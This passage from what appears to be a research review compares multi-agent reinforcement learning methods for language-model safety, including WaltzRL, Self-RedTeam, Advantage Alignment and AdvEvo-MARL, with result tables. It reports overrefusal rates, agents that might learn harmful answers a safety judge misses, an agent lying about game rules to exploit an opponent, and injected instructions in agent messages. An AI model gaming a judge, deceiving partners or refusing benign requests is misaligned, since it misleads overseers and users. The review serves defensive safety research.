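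| Method | Unsafe: WildJailbreak | Unsafe: FORTRESS | Unsafe: StrongREJECT | Overrefusal: OR-Bench | Overrefusal: FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained | 39.0 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| One model, untrained, with filter | 16.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 48.7 | 11.0 |
| One model, trained | 13.2 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| One model, trained, with filter | 7.3 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 20.7 | 9.2 |
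| Two agents, untrained | 19.4 | 17.0 | 3.8 | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| Untrained model given correct labels | 10.6 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 28.2 | 5.0 |
| WaltzRL | 4.6 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 5.4 |

The main results compare the trained pair with one untrained model. Unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fall from 39.0% to 4.6%, and overrefusals on OR-Bench fall from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training a single model on the answering agent's reward achieves 75% of the first reduction and 94% of the second.

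The second agent made more difference on unfamiliar attacks. WaltzRL's training prompts came from WildJailbreak and OR-Bench, so the harmful FORTRESS prompts are a better test of how well its safety carries over to new attacks. On those prompts, the single trained model gave unsafe answers 22.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the pair. On the harmless FORTRESS prompts, the two systems performed almost equally.

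A second agent also helps without any training. Compared with the untrained model alone, the untrained pair gave roughly half as many unsafe answers on WildJailbreak and 60% fewer overrefusals on OR-Bench. But its adviser interfered too much. It gave advice on 42.6% of the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and on StrongREJECT the pair gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of prompts that the model alone had handled safely. Training reduced the share of ordinary requests that received advice to 6.7%.

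In the version with correct labels, the untrained model had no adviser and instead received a standard sentence, based on the true label, telling it to avoid unsafe content or to avoid overrefusing. This tests how well the model can fix a bad answer when it is told what is wrong but not how to fix it. The rate of unsafe answers was lower than with the untrained adviser (10.6% compared with 19.4%), but the rate of overrefusals was higher (28.2% compared with 18.3%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs reasons before it will answer a request that looks risky. The comparison supports this, because the untrained adviser led to fewer overrefusals even though it misjudged over a third of the answers on OR-Bench.

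The paper lacks a control like the one Zeng and colleagues used to check whether agents need to train together. Such a control would pair the single trained model with an adviser that had completed only the first stage.

Training largely preserved general ability. The answering agent scored 68.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68.0% before training, and 33.8% on the science test GPQA, compared with 34.8%. The full pair won 35.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, slightly below the original model's 37.2%. The main drawback is the extra computation, since the adviser has to read and assess every answer, including those it leaves alone.

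### The judge that sets the reward also scores the test

A language model called WildGuard identified harmful answers and refusals during training, and it also scored the safety and overrefusal tests. If the agents learned to write harmful answers that WildGuard misses, the measured rate of unsafe answers would fall even if the answers were no safer. The single trained model could have learned to do the same, so comparing WaltzRL with it is fairer than comparing WaltzRL with the untrained models.

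An answer can also avoid refusing and still not be useful. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation. The answering agent refuses, and the adviser suggests a neutral overview of different opinions. The revised answer gives that overview but does not address the advantages the user asked about. The paper presents this as a case where an overrefusal was successfully corrected.

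All the prompts were in English and came from fixed sets, whereas a real attacker can adjust an attack after each failure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The agents also had no tools, so the tests cover harmful text but not harmful actions such as leaking a file.

### Training attackers and defenders together

One way to avoid relying on fixed prompts is to train an attacker alongside the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model in both roles. In its method, Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request and the defender responds. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker wins if the defender answers harmfully or refuses a harmless request.

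Liu and colleagues prove that if neither side could do better by changing its strategy, the defender would be safe against every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. Since the defender could always refuse, no prompt can push its score below zero at that point. But whether an answer counts as safe depends on the judge's scoring, and real training may never reach that point.

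The most useful control trains only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, with some ordinary supervised training added in both trained versions to preserve conversational quality:

| Training | Unsafe answers on WildJailbreak (%) | Harmless adversarial prompts answered (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
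| Attacker and defender | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Training both roles reduced unsafe answers by a further 13 points but slightly increased overrefusal. Attackers trained against a fixed defender came to use one tactic in 86.3% of their attacks. When the defender kept learning, no tactic made up more than 30%. These scores can't be compared with WaltzRL's because the two papers report very different starting scores for the same Llama model on WildJailbreak, 67.5% and 39.0%.

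Unlike WaltzRL, Self-RedTeam was tested against attacks that adapt to the defender's replies, with results scored by models that had played no part in training. The trained models did better than the originals in every case, though sometimes only modestly. An attack that unfolds over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time against the trained 14B model, compared with 76% against the original.

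*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues against using one model for both roles because shared weights entangle the two goals, so the attacker may refuse to write attacks. Its method, AdvGame, trains separate models whose goals are not exact opposites. AdvGame also replaces absolute scores with comparisons between pairs of responses, which the paper suggests may reduce reward hacking.

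Self-RedTeam uses two agents to train one safer model. Users interact only with the defender, so the method does not address how agents behave in a team.

### Cooperation between agents with separate interests

Agents with different owners raise another safety problem, because each may gain by exploiting the other. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied how reinforcement learning affects this problem. In their game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors decides which agent values each coin at 10 and which at 1. The agents exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins.

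If the agents are honest and the one that values the coins more takes all ten, the pair earns 100 per round, an average of 50 each. If both claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one agent and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 each.

When each agent trained on its own reward, every model family tested became greedy. The agents told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. *CoopEval* (2026) likewise concludes from older research that independent learning tends towards defection in one-shot dilemmas, although its own experiments test rules that sustain cooperation and involve no training.

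Piche and colleagues trained agents on a joint reward, the sum of both rewards, which solved the original problem but created another. They also trained agents with a method called Advantage Alignment. The table shows average rewards per round for Qwen2.5-7B.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint reward | Joint reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
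| Joint reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the joint reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other but kept giving coins to an unfamiliar, greedy agent, because the joint reward had never given them a reason to protect themselves. This weakness is minor inside a team with one owner but serious once the team's agents deal with outsiders.

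Advantage Alignment teaches agents to return good treatment and punish bad. It replaces an agent's advantage at round t with

Aₜ + βγBₜ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏAₖ,

where A is the agent's own advantage, B is its partner's, the sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ discounts older rounds and β sets the strength of the effect. Take β and γ as 1 and suppose there has been one earlier round. An action costs the agent 1 and benefits its partner by 2. If the earlier round went well for the agent (+1), the total is −1 + 2 = +1 and training reinforces the generous action. If it went badly (−1), the total is −1 − 2 = −3 and training discourages it.

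Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to earn as much as possible against fixed opponents. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which ran with little reasoning, learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which hand wins. A new agent learned to cooperate when its opponent had been trained with Advantage Alignment.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs turned greedy, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. The experiments also cover only two players.

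### Safety while a team does its work

Two papers describe training whole teams to resist attacks. In *Evo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include safety in a joint reward. A chain of three agents analyses a problem, solves it and checks the answer. Meanwhile, a program inserts harmful instructions into their messages, keeps the attacks that work and produces variations on them. The team earns 1 if the final response is safe and another 0.5 if it is correct, with penalties for unsafe or incorrect responses.

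With 1.5-billion-parameter models, training lowered the success rate of attacks from 69% to 48% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Accuracy on 100 mathematics problems rose from 43% to 48%, a gain of only five problems, so the team became safer without losing accuracy. However, Pan and colleagues tested safety and mathematics separately, so the results don't show how the team behaves when an attack arrives during a task.

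In the follow-up, *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked teams of three agents while the teams worked on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and coding problems. This time the attackers were language models that trained alongside the team. The table shows how often the team produced a harmful final response when the attack came through the user's instructions and every agent could message all the others.

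| Team | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 28.3 | 29.3 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained, with an inspector agent | 8.3 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 6.7 | 11.1 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, untrained | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Training more than halved the harmful responses on all three kinds of task, and the trained 7B team's accuracy rose slightly. But adding an agent to inspect messages achieved most of that reduction without training. On the 60 mathematics problems, the trained team beat the inspected team by one problem. A team built on GPT-4o mini was safer than both, so the choice of model mattered more than training the team.

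Agents often behaved unsafely along the way, even when the final response was safe. In the trained 7B team, 28% to 40% of agents did something unsafe during these attacks. The paper's text gives this share as below 35% in all settings, but the highest figure in its results table is 50%, for a team of 3B models.

Pan and colleagues also found that training the defenders jointly rather than individually improved resistance by 12% against an attack that corrupts one agent's role description, and improved task performance by up to 4%. This is the most direct evidence here that safety training works better on a team than on its members separately.

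The printed training formula makes it hard to tell what caused that gain. For each attempt, it calculates an agent's advantage by subtracting the team's average reward from the agent's own. Leaving aside a small term for format, suppose two agents earn 1.5 for safe, correct work and a third earns −0.5 for an unsafe but correct response. The average is 0.83, so the advantages are +0.67, +0.67 and −1.33. If all three are unsafe in the same way, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. Any part of the reward that all the agents share also cancels out. A program that followed this formula exactly would train agents to be safer than their teammates, but they would learn nothing from an attempt in which they all failed in the same way.

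Even this experiment counts only harmful text as harm. None of these training studies counts harmful actions taken with tools, such as deleting files or sending private data. In a chart of representative work up to May 2026, Zhang marks no training method as a direct study of safety, only test suites for attacks on agents, such as AgentDojo. The leak of customer addresses in the spreadsheet project could easily pass a check for harmful text, because a bug report with a data file attached looks like ordinary work.
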